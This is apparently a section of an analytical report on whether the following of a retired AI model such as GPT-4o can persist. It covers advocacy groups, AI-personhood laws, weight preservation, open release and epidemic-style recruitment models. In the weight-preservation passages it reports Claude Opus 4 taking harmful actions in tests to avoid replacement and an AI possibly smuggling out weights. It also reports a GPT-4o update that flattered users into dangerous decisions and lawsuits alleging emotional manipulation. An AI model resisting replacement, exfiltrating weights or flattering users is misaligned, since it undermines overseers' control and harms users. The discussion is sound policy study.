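How much a group is harmed by losing its leader also depends on what the leader did for it. Freeman (2014) argues in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* that removing a leader is most likely to work when the leader still provides functions the organisation needs. GPT-4o gave individual users company and help with their work, and it apparently wrote some of their appeals, but there is no sign that it raised money for the #keep4o campaign or set its strategy. The personas that Lopez studied were closer to leaders, because they wrote most of what their users posted and may have suggested moving to other models. If Freeman is right, shutting down a model should damage their followings more than it damages #keep4o.

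Storing a model is more like capturing a leader than killing one, because the company can run the model again. Johnston found that killing leaders was probably more effective than capturing them, and Jordan says her own results agree, but Price found no reliable difference. If Johnston and Jordan are right, deleting a model's weights should weaken its following more than storing them does. That would fit the finding that people who hope to get a companion back keep trying.

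An imprisoned leader can sometimes send instructions to followers, but a stored AI model can't. Hope that the model will return may also stop supporters from settling on a new purpose, just as a church that expected its founder back next month would have little reason to choose a successor. Storing the model could therefore keep a following together for a few years but leave it less able to cope if the company then deletes the model.

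GPT-4o talked to each of its users in private, and a chatbot's user loses the whole relationship at once. Most members of a large armed group rarely if ever meet their leader, so their daily lives may change little when the leader dies. GPT-4o's users also lack a common doctrine, since each had different conversations and many had a companion of their own. For both reasons, an AI's following should be more fragile than a church or an armed group of the same size. It should, however, avoid a struggle between rival heirs, because nobody can claim to succeed thousands of separate companions.

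People ran the campaign for GPT-4o. They wrote the petitions, arranged the vigil in San Francisco and paid for the screen in Times Square, and the shutdown left all of them free to continue. Losing those organisers would be closer to what Jordan, Price and Johnston studied. GPT-4o had no deputy to take over, which would be a serious weakness if the model had been running the campaign, since Price expects removing a leader to work best when a successor is hard to find.

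GPT-4o's role in the #keep4o campaign is more like that of a prisoner whose release the campaigners demand than that of a commander. A campaign to free a prisoner can continue for decades while the prisoner is out of reach, because other people run it, but it can't continue once the prisoner is dead.

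## How long organisations, laws and offices last, and how they are undone

The people who wrote petitions for GPT-4o will eventually tire, fall ill or take up other causes. Their support can outlast them if they put it into a form such as a corporation, a law or a public office, where new people replace those who leave. These forms also end, usually for reasons that have little to do with whether an AI is running.

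### UFAIR after GPT-4o

UFAIR should be a good test of whether an organisation needs the AI that inspired it. Its nonprofit status means only that it has no owners who can share its profits. Federal tax exemption is a separate status, which UFAIR did not claim in its October 2025 announcement.

Maya cannot legally be a director, although UFAIR calls her a cofounder. Texas requires a nonprofit corporation to have at least three directors, so if UFAIR incorporated there, the three humans in Al-Sibai's count would be just enough for a board. Losing one of them could cause the corporation more legal trouble than losing all seven AIs.

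There is little sign that UFAIR has any money. CodeX TechIndex lists no funding for it and gives its revenue model as "Licensing" and its market as "Corporate Legal". These labels hardly fit a campaign against deleting chatbots, which suggests that nobody checked the entry closely. The entry's August 2026 date is only when somebody opened the page, so its "Active" status could be much older. Yet the entry seems to be the only public trace of UFAIR since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

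If UFAIR has gone quiet, it may be because it lost the model, but it may never have been able to do much. In the autumn of 2025, while subscribers could still talk to GPT-4o, an Ohio House committee held three hearings on House Bill 469, which would declare all AI systems nonsentient and which UFAIR had every reason to oppose. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* lists as witnesses the bill's sponsor, two supporters, two people who took neither side, and one opponent, David Edmonson of TechNet, a technology trade association. None of them was from UFAIR, which said at about that time that its work spanned more than 15 countries.

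Members could have kept talking to several of their AI colleagues all year, through the API or on other companies' models. So neither UFAIR's survival on paper nor its apparent silence shows whether it could do without GPT-4o.

Tax records may eventually help show whether UFAIR is still active. American groups that claim tax exemption must send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a return every year. A group that normally takes in $50,000 or less can send an electronic postcard, which gives little more than its name and address, an officer's name and confirmation that its income is still that low. A group that misses three years in a row automatically loses its exemption. For a group that began in December 2024 and uses the calendar year, the third missed return would be the one for 2026, due in May 2027. Even if UFAIR had stopped work in its first week, the IRS would not yet have revoked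 any exemption it had claimed.

The same delay makes survival rates for very small nonprofits unreliable. In 2011, when the IRS first published the results of the three-year rule, about 275,000 organisations had lost their exemption, out of fewer than two million on its books, or more than one in eight. The IRS believed that the vast majority had already closed. This share isn't a yearly closure rate, because the closures had built up over many years when the smallest groups didn't have to file.

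Businesses leave better records, and about half of new American ones close within five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A volunteer group might last longer because it can survive on almost no income, or close sooner because nobody's living depends on it. UFAIR is new, and the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations are especially likely to fail because their members are still learning their roles and outsiders have little reason to trust them yet.

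An organisation's directors can vote to dissolve it, and a state can dissolve it if it stops filing reports. Often nobody decides to close it, and the last active member just stops answering emails. When an American charity dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charitable purpose, not to its members. Money given to an AI-rights charity could therefore outlast the charity, but be controlled by people who may care about something else.

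### Laws against AI personhood

No legislature seems to have passed a law that protects an AI system or requires anyone to keep one running. The review panel and registry that UFAIR wants are still proposals, and Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights is a policy the company can change.

American legislators have instead passed laws that deny AI *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, for example by owning property or suing. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood or declare it non-conscious. Four of these bills have become law. The most recent is Tennessee's, which the law firm Orrick says excludes AI from the definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person". The final votes were 93–2 and 26–6, according to the bill-tracking website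 FastDemocracy.

| State | What the law or bill does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, nature and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI, animals, nature and inanimate objects | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" | Law since April 2026 |
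| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personhood | In a House committee, with no hearing listed since 13 November 2025 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Deny personhood to AI | Described as pending in June 2026 |

The last row comes from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which also listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after it had become law. Some of its other listings may also have been out of date, since Washington's legislature, for example, had finished its session in March.

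The first of these laws came too early to be a backlash against people who campaign for AIs. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT existed, and that the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights, with AI almost an afterthought. In Washington, a legislator introduced a bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. He called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes Idaho's and Utah's laws as reactions to efforts to extend personhood to animals, nature and sentient AI together.

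Sponsors of the newer bills do talk about AI. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's, told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worried that a company whose self-driving car crashed might blame the software, and he mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. Tennessee's sponsors complained about robots serving as chief executives and chatbots on ballots. Legislators seem to have noticed organised advocacy much less than users' attachment to AI, so a movement that publicises AI marriages to win sympathy may give its opponents their best example.

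Ohio has already passed one law of this kind against a different movement. In February 2019, voters in Toledo approved a bill of rights for Lake Erie. That summer the state legislature barred nature and ecosystems from having standing in Ohio's courts, and in February 2020 a federal judge struck down the city's measure as too vague. AI advocates who won over one city council could likewise gain a short-lived local protection and provoke a statewide rule against what they wanted.

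A ban on AI personhood does not rule out other legal protections for AI. The law protects historic buildings and endangered species without treating them as persons, and it could similarly require a review before anyone deleted a model. UFAIR did not ask for more than this in its petition. It attributes to Maya the statement, "This is not a demand for personhood."

The bans also don't apply to the human organisations that support an AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah both recognise corporations as persons, so UFAIR could sue in either state even though Maya could not. A company of the type Bayern proposed, which does whatever its software decides, might also escape a simple ban because the legal person would be the company rather than the software.

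Ohio's bill goes further and would stop AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or marrying (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That would probably rule out Bayern's method in Ohio, though an organiser could set up the company in another state.

### Repeal, expiry and entrenchment

None of the state laws against AI personhood contains an expiry date or a scientific review, and none distinguishes today's AI from later AI. But a state legislature can repeal an ordinary law by the same kind of majority that passed it, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it argues that every such law "closes the question of AI personhood permanently". Courts can also strike a law down, Congress can override state law on many subjects, and officials can stop enforcing a law that has not been repealed.

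Laws last partly because repealing them takes as much work as passing them. Maynard's three AI bills all passed Oklahoma's House but "got caught up in the Senate", he told HPPR (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). He can introduce only eight bills a year. A legislator who wanted to repeal a ban on AI personhood would have to use one of their eight bills on it and would face the same obstacles. A law that protected an AI would also be hard to repeal, if anyone could get it passed.

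The present bans also have wide political support. In March 2026 a coalition that included the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the teachers' union, the actors' union and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio published 34 principles for AI. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that the coalition's demands included a ban on legal personhood for AI. A change of governing party is unlikely to threaten a law that both sides support.

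A *sunset clause* reverses the effect of inertia. The law expires on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, so its supporters have to find the time and the votes. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Texas applies the idea to whole agencies, reviewing most of them about every 12 years. Since 1977 it has abolished or merged more than 80, but most agencies survive their reviews.

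How much a sunset clause shortens a law's life depends on how often the date comes round. If a legislature renews the law with probability $q$ at each review, and reviews it every $k$ years, the chance that it is still in force after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = q^{\,t/k}$$

where $t$ is a multiple of $k$. Suppose $q$ is 0.8. With a review every 12 years, the law has a 51% chance of lasting 36 years. With a review every four years, it has only a 13% chance, though each vote is just as friendly.

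*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues against any lasting decision on AI personhood for now. A sunset clause would suit that position well, because a ban on AI personhood could lapse without irreversible damage and the legislature could pass it again. But if a law against deleting an AI lapsed for even a week, the owner could legally delete every copy of the weights, and renewing the law would not bring the model back. Supporters who accepted a sunset clause to get such a law passed would have to win every renewal, because the model could be permanently lost after a single defeat.

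An AI's supporters might therefore prefer *entrenchment*, which makes a law harder to change than ordinary laws, usually by putting it in a constitution. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and so does repealing one. Prohibition, which had this protection, took effect in January 1920 and lasted almost 14 years, until enough states had turned against it to repeal it. Entrenchment can keep a law in force after most people have stopped wanting it, but entrenching one takes far more support than any AI has.

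### Two counts of dead agencies

A law to protect AIs would probably need an agency to enforce it, and political scientists have tried to measure how long agencies last. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations in the executive departments of the US government in 1923. Fifty years later, 148 of them, or about 85%, still existed. By contrast, David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997.

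The two results differ mainly because the two men chose their agencies differently. Kaufman started with organisations that had survived until 1923, some of them for more than a century, and checked which were still there in 1973. His method missed any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, such as the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Depression but existed only from 1935 to 1943. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he included those that lasted only a few years.

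A rough calculation shows how far apart the two counts are. Kaufman's survivors imply that about 0.34% of agencies ended each year, at which rate half would last 200 years. For Lewis, suppose that new agencies appeared at an even pace over $T$ years and that a constant share $h$ of them ended each year. The share still alive at the end would be

$$S = \frac{1 - e^{-hT}}{hT}$$

With $T = 51$ and $S = 0.38$, $h$ is about 4.7% a year, and half of all new agencies would be gone within 15 years. Neither rate was constant, and many of the agencies Lewis counted were probably never meant to be permanent. Still, Lewis's figure is the better guide for a new office for AI protection, because that office would start with no history and few allies. Kaufman's would apply only after the office had lasted for decades.

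Lewis also found that political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies were abolished, as they were in more danger once their opponents came to power. In later work he found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president's control, for instance by giving their heads fixed terms. A body that protected AIs would be vulnerable if only one party had wanted it. It would also need money every year, and a legislature that did not dare to abolish it could cut its budget until it had no staff left to carry out inspections.

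### Officeholders

In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania, Edi Rama, presented the chatbot Diella as the minister who would oversee public procurement. It was already helping people use government services online. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. Diella's title therefore depends on his authority, and a successor who disliked the idea could end it without waiting for a term to expire. A leader can give an AI a position like this even if few other people support it.

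Some AIs have also run for office through human candidates. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts in Wyoming and abroad. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let VIC, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, make the decisions. OpenAI shut down a version of VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning, but Miller stayed in the race and received 327 of about 11,000 votes. In Britain that summer, Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes.

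Miller's candidacy could survive the shutdown because he was legally the candidate. If he had won, he would have held the mayor's powers whether or not VIC was still operating, and nobody could have made him follow its advice. This is a very simple example of the third view's argument about control.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone holding public office because of support for an AI, whether chosen by its followers or given a legal duty to protect it. The closest example may be Kyle Fish's job at Anthropic, which hired him in 2024 to study whether AI models have interests that matter morally. But an employer can end such a job much more easily than a legislature can remove a commissioner.

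However, governments have created offices for others who cannot vote or speak for themselves. Israel's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations in 2001. When the first commissioner's five-year term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another, and it abolished the post in 2010. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy in 2012. Wales created its commissioner by a 2015 law, with a seven-year term, and the office still exists under its second commissioner. Three cases can't establish a typical lifespan, but two of the offices lost their holder or their independence within six years.

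Israel's case also shows that an office can end without anyone removing the person in it. Legislators who want to avoid a fight can wait for the term to run out and leave the post empty. An official may also lose an election, resign, die, or be dismissed by whoever made the appointment. Impeachment and recall are slower and rarer.

The length of an official's term matters most when support for the AI is fading. A politician elected with the votes of an AI's followers would face the voters again within a few years, and would have little reason to keep mentioning the AI if most of those followers had lost interest. A commissioner appointed for seven years would not depend on their votes, though she could do little for the AI if its owner had deleted its weights in her first month.

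The times below assume that somebody with the power to end the arrangement wants to do so.

| Form | What sustains it | Who can end it | Typical time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy organisation | Directors, and money or volunteers | Its directors, or the state if it stops filing | Weeks or months to dissolve; about three years for the IRS to strike off one that has stopped filing |
| Ordinary law | The effort that repeal requires | The legislature, a court or a higher level of government | One legislative session with a willing majority; a year or more in court |
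| Law with a sunset clause | Regular votes to renew it | The legislature, by not voting | Until the next expiry date, ten years for the 1994 weapons ban |
| Constitutional protection | The large majority needed to change it | A majority of the same size | Years, and almost 14 for Prohibition |
| Public agency | Its founding law, its budget and its allies | The legislature, or the executive if it created the agency | One budget or session; half of new agencies gone in about 15 years on Lewis's figures |
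| Human officeholder | A term of office | Voters, whoever made the appointment, or a legislature | The rest of the term, often two to seven years, or less if dismissal is allowed |
| AI with an official title | The politician who granted it | The same politician or a successor | Days |

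## Whether followers can bring a switched-off AI back

A foundation, a law or a commissioner could work on an AI's behalf for decades, but the AI would gain nothing unless it could run again or a later AI with similar aims ran in its place. Followers can influence later AIs without bringing the old one back. OpenAI adjusted its newer models in response to GPT-4o's users, so some of what those users liked, such as its warm tone, may survive in them. A warm tone is hardly an aim, though, and the campaigners did not accept the newer models as a replacement.

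Bringing back the model itself gets harder with each step its owner takes.

| What the owner has done | What followers would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Removed the model from the app | Persuade the company to put it back, or build their own app on the API |
| Removed it from the API | Persuade the company to reopen access, or buy private capacity |
| Stored the weights unused | Get the company, a court or a legislature to have the model run or the weights released |
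| Deleted the weights | Find a copy somewhere else, or settle for an imitation |

Users have pushed companies to reverse changes to an app, as with GPT-4o in August 2025 and, in part, Replika. In both cases the company could still run the old version and had paying customers to lose. Public pressure seems never to have made a company reopen an API or take a model out of storage.

GPT-4o's followers might not have to change OpenAI's mind if they could afford the dedicated capacity that the company may sell after the January shutdown. If the owners of all 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection paid $20 a month, they would raise about $1.5 million a year. OpenAI gives no price and tells developers to contact its sales team, so it is unclear whether that would be enough. The company would have to reserve chips that would often sit idle and pay engineers to keep old software working.

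A model can also remain available from another seller. Amazon Bedrock and a Google-managed cloud service both sell access to Anthropic's Claude models and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, set their own retirement dates.

Restoring GPT-4o might not restore the companion a user remembers, because the model's weights do not include what ChatGPT had saved about each user or the instructions OpenAI gave the model. Someone who had kept no old conversations would get back a model with no record of them.

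### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid replacement when the testers left it no other option.

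Anthropic also interviews models about their development and use when it retires them, and records any preferences they express about future models, but it does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for those users.

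The promise to keep the weights has limits. If Anthropic closed, whoever took over its assets could sell or delete the weights. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, allows an exception in extreme cases such as a legal requirement. Anthropic also doesn't promise to run the models it stores, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to how many there are. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

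Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, left it available to all paying users of its app and, on request, through the API, so retirement changed very little for subscribers. In its interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review and post the essays but do not edit them.

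Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, and by early December 2026 it had retired seven more from its API. It chose Opus 3 partly because many people loved the model, "both inside and outside Anthropic". At OpenAI, a staff member publicly hoped that GPT-4o would die soon. Support from a few employees may help a model more than thousands of signatures, though two companies are too few to establish that.

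OpenAI does not seem to have made a comparable promise. It defines "shutdown" as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, which leaves open whether the weights are kept. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer called Lify asked whether OpenAI keeps or deletes them and proposed letting outsiders comment before it retires a major model. The thread shows no reply. Anthropic, however, promises less notice than OpenAI, with a minimum of 60 days.

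People suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o may, for now, be doing more to preserve the model than its admirers are. ITHome reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven more suits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. American courts expect companies to keep evidence relevant to a lawsuit, so OpenAI may not be free to delete the model until these cases end.

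### Why nobody can take published weights back

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, writes that copies of released models spread quickly, and that thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A company that regretted publishing a model could take down its own copy, but it could not delete the copies on other people's disks. If 1,000 people had copies and each was 99% likely to delete theirs on request, the chance that every copy would disappear would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000.

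Asking for open weights is therefore a different kind of demand from asking for continued service. If OpenAI put GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, its followers would have to keep up the pressure indefinitely, as they learned in February 2026. If OpenAI published the weights, most followers could stop campaigning immediately, and a few enthusiasts could keep the model running permanently.

While the weights are in storage, either side can settle the matter permanently. Let $a$ be the chance in any year that the weights become public and $b$ the chance that the owner deletes every copy. If both stay constant, the chance that publication comes first is

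$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a$ at 1% and $b$ at 4%, this is 20%. If a promise not to delete the model cut $b$ to 0.5%, it would rise to 67%, even though the company was no more willing to publish. The opensource4o coalition's fallback demand is thus worth more than it seems, provided that people keep asking for release. If they lose interest, $a$ will fall too.

Even if OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, most supporters could not run the model on their own computers. OpenAI has never disclosed its size, but *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates 200 to 500 billion weights. At one byte each, they would need 200 to 500 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times what a good home graphics card has. Most supporters would therefore need a firm to run the model for them. The non-commercial research licence that *Save GPT-4o* asks for would probably stop firms from selling that service, while Apache 2.0 would allow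 it.

### The argument over GPT-4o's weights

Lify argues that GPT-4o was the main system through which the public met AI in 2025, and compares deleting it to deleting the source documents of a historic moment. Researchers also have an interest in the weights. OpenAI (2024) itself wrote in a comment to a US government agency that open weights help academics study how models work internally. But neither preservation nor research requires publishing the weights. A library could hold a sealed copy, and approved researchers could study the model on OpenAI's own computers. Lify does not ask for access, only to know what happens to the weights.

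The accessibility argument is that neurodivergent people rely on GPT-4o, so somebody must run it. *Open Source GPT-4o* urges supporters to file disability complaints with the US Department of Justice. The petition had 1,234 signatures on the day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). Users' accounts are good evidence that the model helped them, but weaker evidence that they need this particular model, because there seems to be no trial comparing it with newer ones for the same purposes.

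The petition also points out that xAI has published the weights of two older models, Grok-1 and Grok-2.5. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as saying in early 2025 that the company was considering open-sourcing models that were no longer state of the art. That August, two days before withdrawing GPT-4o from most users, OpenAI released the weights of two new models under the Apache 2.0 license (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). So it does not object to open weights as such, though it may not want rivals to study a former flagship model.

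OpenAI's main safety argument is that it can respond to misuse only while people use a model through its services. In the 2024 comment, it described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. ITHome recounts that a GPT-4o update in late April 2025 made the model so eager to please that it endorsed plainly dangerous decisions, and that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the update from people who had downloaded the weights.

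Publishing GPT-4o would probably add little to the danger from hacking or weapons. The Centre for Future Generations puts the best open models only about 15% behind the best closed ones, so they must have overtaken a model from May 2024 some time ago. But the lawsuits allege harms that come from how GPT-4o talks to people, which is what its followers want to preserve. If it were published, no company could step in when a user in crisis was talking to it.

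The coalition's argument that OpenAI rated the model a low risk also omits persuasion, one of the four risks the company assessed. Candid.Technology reports that GPT-4o scored just high enough on persuasion for a "medium" rating, which made its overall rating medium. Persuasion may be the most relevant of the four risks for a model with a devoted following. The coalition wants a version from March 2025, before the April update that OpenAI withdrew. But Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March set off the spread of Spiral Personas, and the coalition may be asking for that version.

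A partial release might avoid some problems. The #keep4o movement asked for text-only weights, which would prevent people from using GPT-4o to imitate someone's voice, a risk OpenAI had tested for. But a text-only release would also remove the live video conversations that BlueBeba, the campaigner behind the archival proposal, still enjoys.

### Whether to keep the weights or delete them

Keeping the weights normally looks like the better choice, because a company can delete them later but cannot undo a deletion. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom accepts that the case for Anthropic's policy is considerable but thinks the company should not have promised to follow it. Developers often discover what a model can do months after releasing it. If a stored model turned out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, keeping it might be reckless, since criminals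 could steal the weights or an AI could smuggle them out.

The owner's choice depends on four quantities. Let $v$ be the yearly value of being able to run the model again, $s$ the yearly cost of storage, $p$ the chance in a year that the weights escape, and $H$ the harm if they do. Keeping them makes sense while

$$v > s + pH$$

For GPT-4o, $H$ is probably modest, so even a small $v$ is enough. For a model that could help cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, a one-in-a-million chance of escape each year adds $10 million to the annual cost of keeping it.

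One of Haggstrom's readers suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. This would lower $p$ and limit how long the risk lasted. But if the model had a following, the date would give campaigners a deadline to organise around, as the announced retirement of GPT-4o did.

Haggstrom also rejects preserving models to keep them from resisting replacement. He thinks that if people must adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should never have deployed it. Anthropic thinks it should both train models to accept retirement and make retirement less threatening to them. Its evidence that models resist replacement comes from invented scenarios, and neither of its announcements reports a test of whether promising to keep a model's weights helps. A simple test would be to run the same scenarios twice, telling the model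 in only one run that its weights will be kept, and compare the number of harmful actions.

De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with imagined updates is somewhat better evidence that preservation makes retirement easier for users. But the participants imagined being able to talk to their old companion again, which is much more than a stored file offers. A company would probably comfort users more by keeping a retired model available, as Anthropic did with Opus 3, than by promising to store a model that nobody can use.

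No developer seems to have announced that it was deleting the weights of a model with a large following, so it is unknown whether deletion would provoke more resistance than storage. Research on reactance suggests that people come to accept a loss they know to be final, but followers might not believe that a deletion was final. A company can prove that it still has a model by running it for an outside inspector, but it cannot prove that it has kept no copy. Some followers could therefore go on hoping for the model's return after the last copy was gone.

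## When shutting the AI down stops being enough

Followers of an AI that has been shut down can still recruit other people, even if they never get the AI back. Their following can last indefinitely if they replace everyone who leaves, but it will shrink if it relied on the AI to attract people.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let $N$ be the number of supporters. Each month the AI itself brings in $a$ new ones, mostly users who have grown attached to it. Each existing supporter recruits $b$ people on average, and a share $d$ of supporters leave. The monthly change is then

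$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a + (b - d)N$$

When nobody can use the AI any more, $a$ is zero, so the following keeps its size only if $b$ is at least $d$.

Suppose two AIs, Iris and Juno, have 10,000 supporters each, and for both of them $a$ is 1,000, $b$ is 0.05 and $d$ is 0.15. Every month each following gains 1,000 people through the AI and 500 through its members, and loses 1,500, so its size doesn't change. The owners then remove both AIs from the app and the API on the same day.

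Iris's supporters keep recruiting at the old rate, but their number halves in about 7 months and falls to about 900 after 24. Juno's supporters are so angry that $b$ rises to 0.16 and stays there, and after 24 months they number about 12,700. Each AI would still have had 10,000 supporters if it had stayed available, so the shutdown reduced Iris's support by about 9,100 and increased Juno's by about 2,700. A count the day before the shutdown would have given the same figure for both.

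It would have helped to know how many recruits came through Juno and how many through its supporters. The supporters avoided a decline only by recruiting more than three times as many people as before, which is a large increase to expect from anger. Suppose instead that Juno had been attracting only 200 people a month and its supporters had been recruiting the other 1,300, so that $b$ was 0.13. The following would have been just as large and steady, but supporters would have needed to recruit only about 15% more people to sustain it without Juno.

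If Iris's owner had shut it down only partially, by removing it from the app but leaving it available to developers, $a$ might have fallen to 100 instead of zero. Iris's following would then have settled at around 1,000 people.

### What the illustration leaves out

Juno's following grows only because its supporters stay angry for two years. If the extra recruiting instead halves every three months, the following starts to shrink within two weeks and has about 1,500 supporters after 24 months. That is about 60% more than Iris has left, but the following is still dying out.

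The shutdown may also raise $d$. If support depends on contact, people will leave faster once they can't talk to the AI. A rise in $d$ from 0.15 to 0.17 would turn Juno's growth into decline even if the anger never faded. The shutdown could also lower $b$, because some supporters will have recruited their friends by showing them the AI.

The equation also makes no distinction between people who move their support to another AI and people who lose interest altogether.

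The size of a following matters less once it has money or a law behind it. A statute stays in force without donations, and an endowment can replace them. Suppose an organisation that campaigns for Iris costs $100,000 a year to run, and its supporters give an average of $25 a year each. It needs 4,000 supporters, and would drop below that about nine months after the shutdown. A $2.5 million endowment earning 4% a year would let it keep its staff even with no supporters.

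### How well epidemic models fit movements

Epidemiologists use similar equations for infections. They pay most attention to the *basic reproductive number*, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else can still catch the disease. The infection spreads if this number is above one. In the illustration, a supporter stays for an average of $1/d$ months and recruits $b$ people a month, so the equivalent number is $b/d$. It is one-third for Iris's following and 1.07 for Juno's after the shutdown. Epidemic models also account for the supply of new people running out, which the simple equation ignores.

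The published model most similar to the illustration is in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010). It adds to a standard epidemic model the chance that someone takes up a behaviour without catching it from anyone, much as a user may grow attached to an AI without knowing its other supporters. While this continues, some people will always have the behaviour, however rarely they pass it on. Without it, the behaviour survives only if people pass it on faster than some threshold rate. Removing an AI from both the app and the API should likewise mean that its following survives only if supporters win over others fast enough.

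Hill and her co-authors tested their model on obesity, using three decades of medical examinations from the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts. People became obese at a rate of about 2% a year, plus half a percentage point for each obese friend, relative or other contact. The model reproduced the historical rise in obesity well, but becoming obese is different from joining a cause. They also found, more generally, that people with the same behaviour tend to cluster, which slows its spread because many of their contacts already share it. Supporters who mostly talk to one another under a hashtag may likewise recruit fewer outsiders than their activity suggests.

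Political parties are more like an AI's following. In *Activist Model of Political Party Growth* (2015), Jeffs, Hayward and colleagues modelled the growth of British parties as an epidemic spread by a small group of active recruiters. If each recruiter produces too few new recruiters, the party eventually dies out. The model closely matched the growth of Labour from 608,000 members in 1947 to about a million in 1953, and of the Scottish National Party (SNP) from 9,500 in 2003 to 25,200 in 2013. It implied that the SNP had almost stopped growing by 2014. That September, Scotland voted against independence, and the party's membership doubled within days, reaching 92,200 by November.

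The SNP's supporters had just lost what they most wanted, as an AI's supporters would in a shutdown, yet far more people joined the party than earlier recruitment suggested. Jeffs and colleagues suspect that many of them came to support independence during the 18-month campaign but joined only after the result. If so, a count of members before the result would have missed many sympathisers. But defeat doesn't always bring recruits. When Labour lost the 1951 general election, its membership fell that year from 908,000 to 876,000 before recovering. The researchers left that year out when they fitted the model.

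Riots are an example of anger that fades. In October 2005 two youths died in an electricity substation near Paris while trying to escape a police patrol, and over the next three weeks riots spread to more than 800 French municipalities. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2017) reproduced the daily course of the riots nationwide with fewer than ten adjustable numbers and a count of young men in each place who had left school without a diploma. Almost everywhere, rioting rose, fell and did not flare up again. In the paper's model, people leave the riots at a constant rate that combines fatigue and fear with arrests. Rioting is also much more dangerous than posting on X, so three weeks is a poor guide to how long users will stay angry about a chatbot.

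Ideas can last much longer. Feynman diagrams are drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted several epidemic models to the diagrams' spread in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The models fitted well and suggested that each user passed the diagrams on to many others mainly because physicists kept using them for years. In the illustration, a low $d$ has the same effect. If only 1% of supporters left each month, the AI's following would last even if each supporter recruited one person in eight years. People who support an AI out of moral conviction might stay that long, though physicists also had professional reasons to keep using the diagrams.

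Bettencourt and colleagues point out that taking up a competing idea has the same mathematical effect as being vaccinated. A popular rival AI could therefore limit an old one's following by winning people who might otherwise have joined it.

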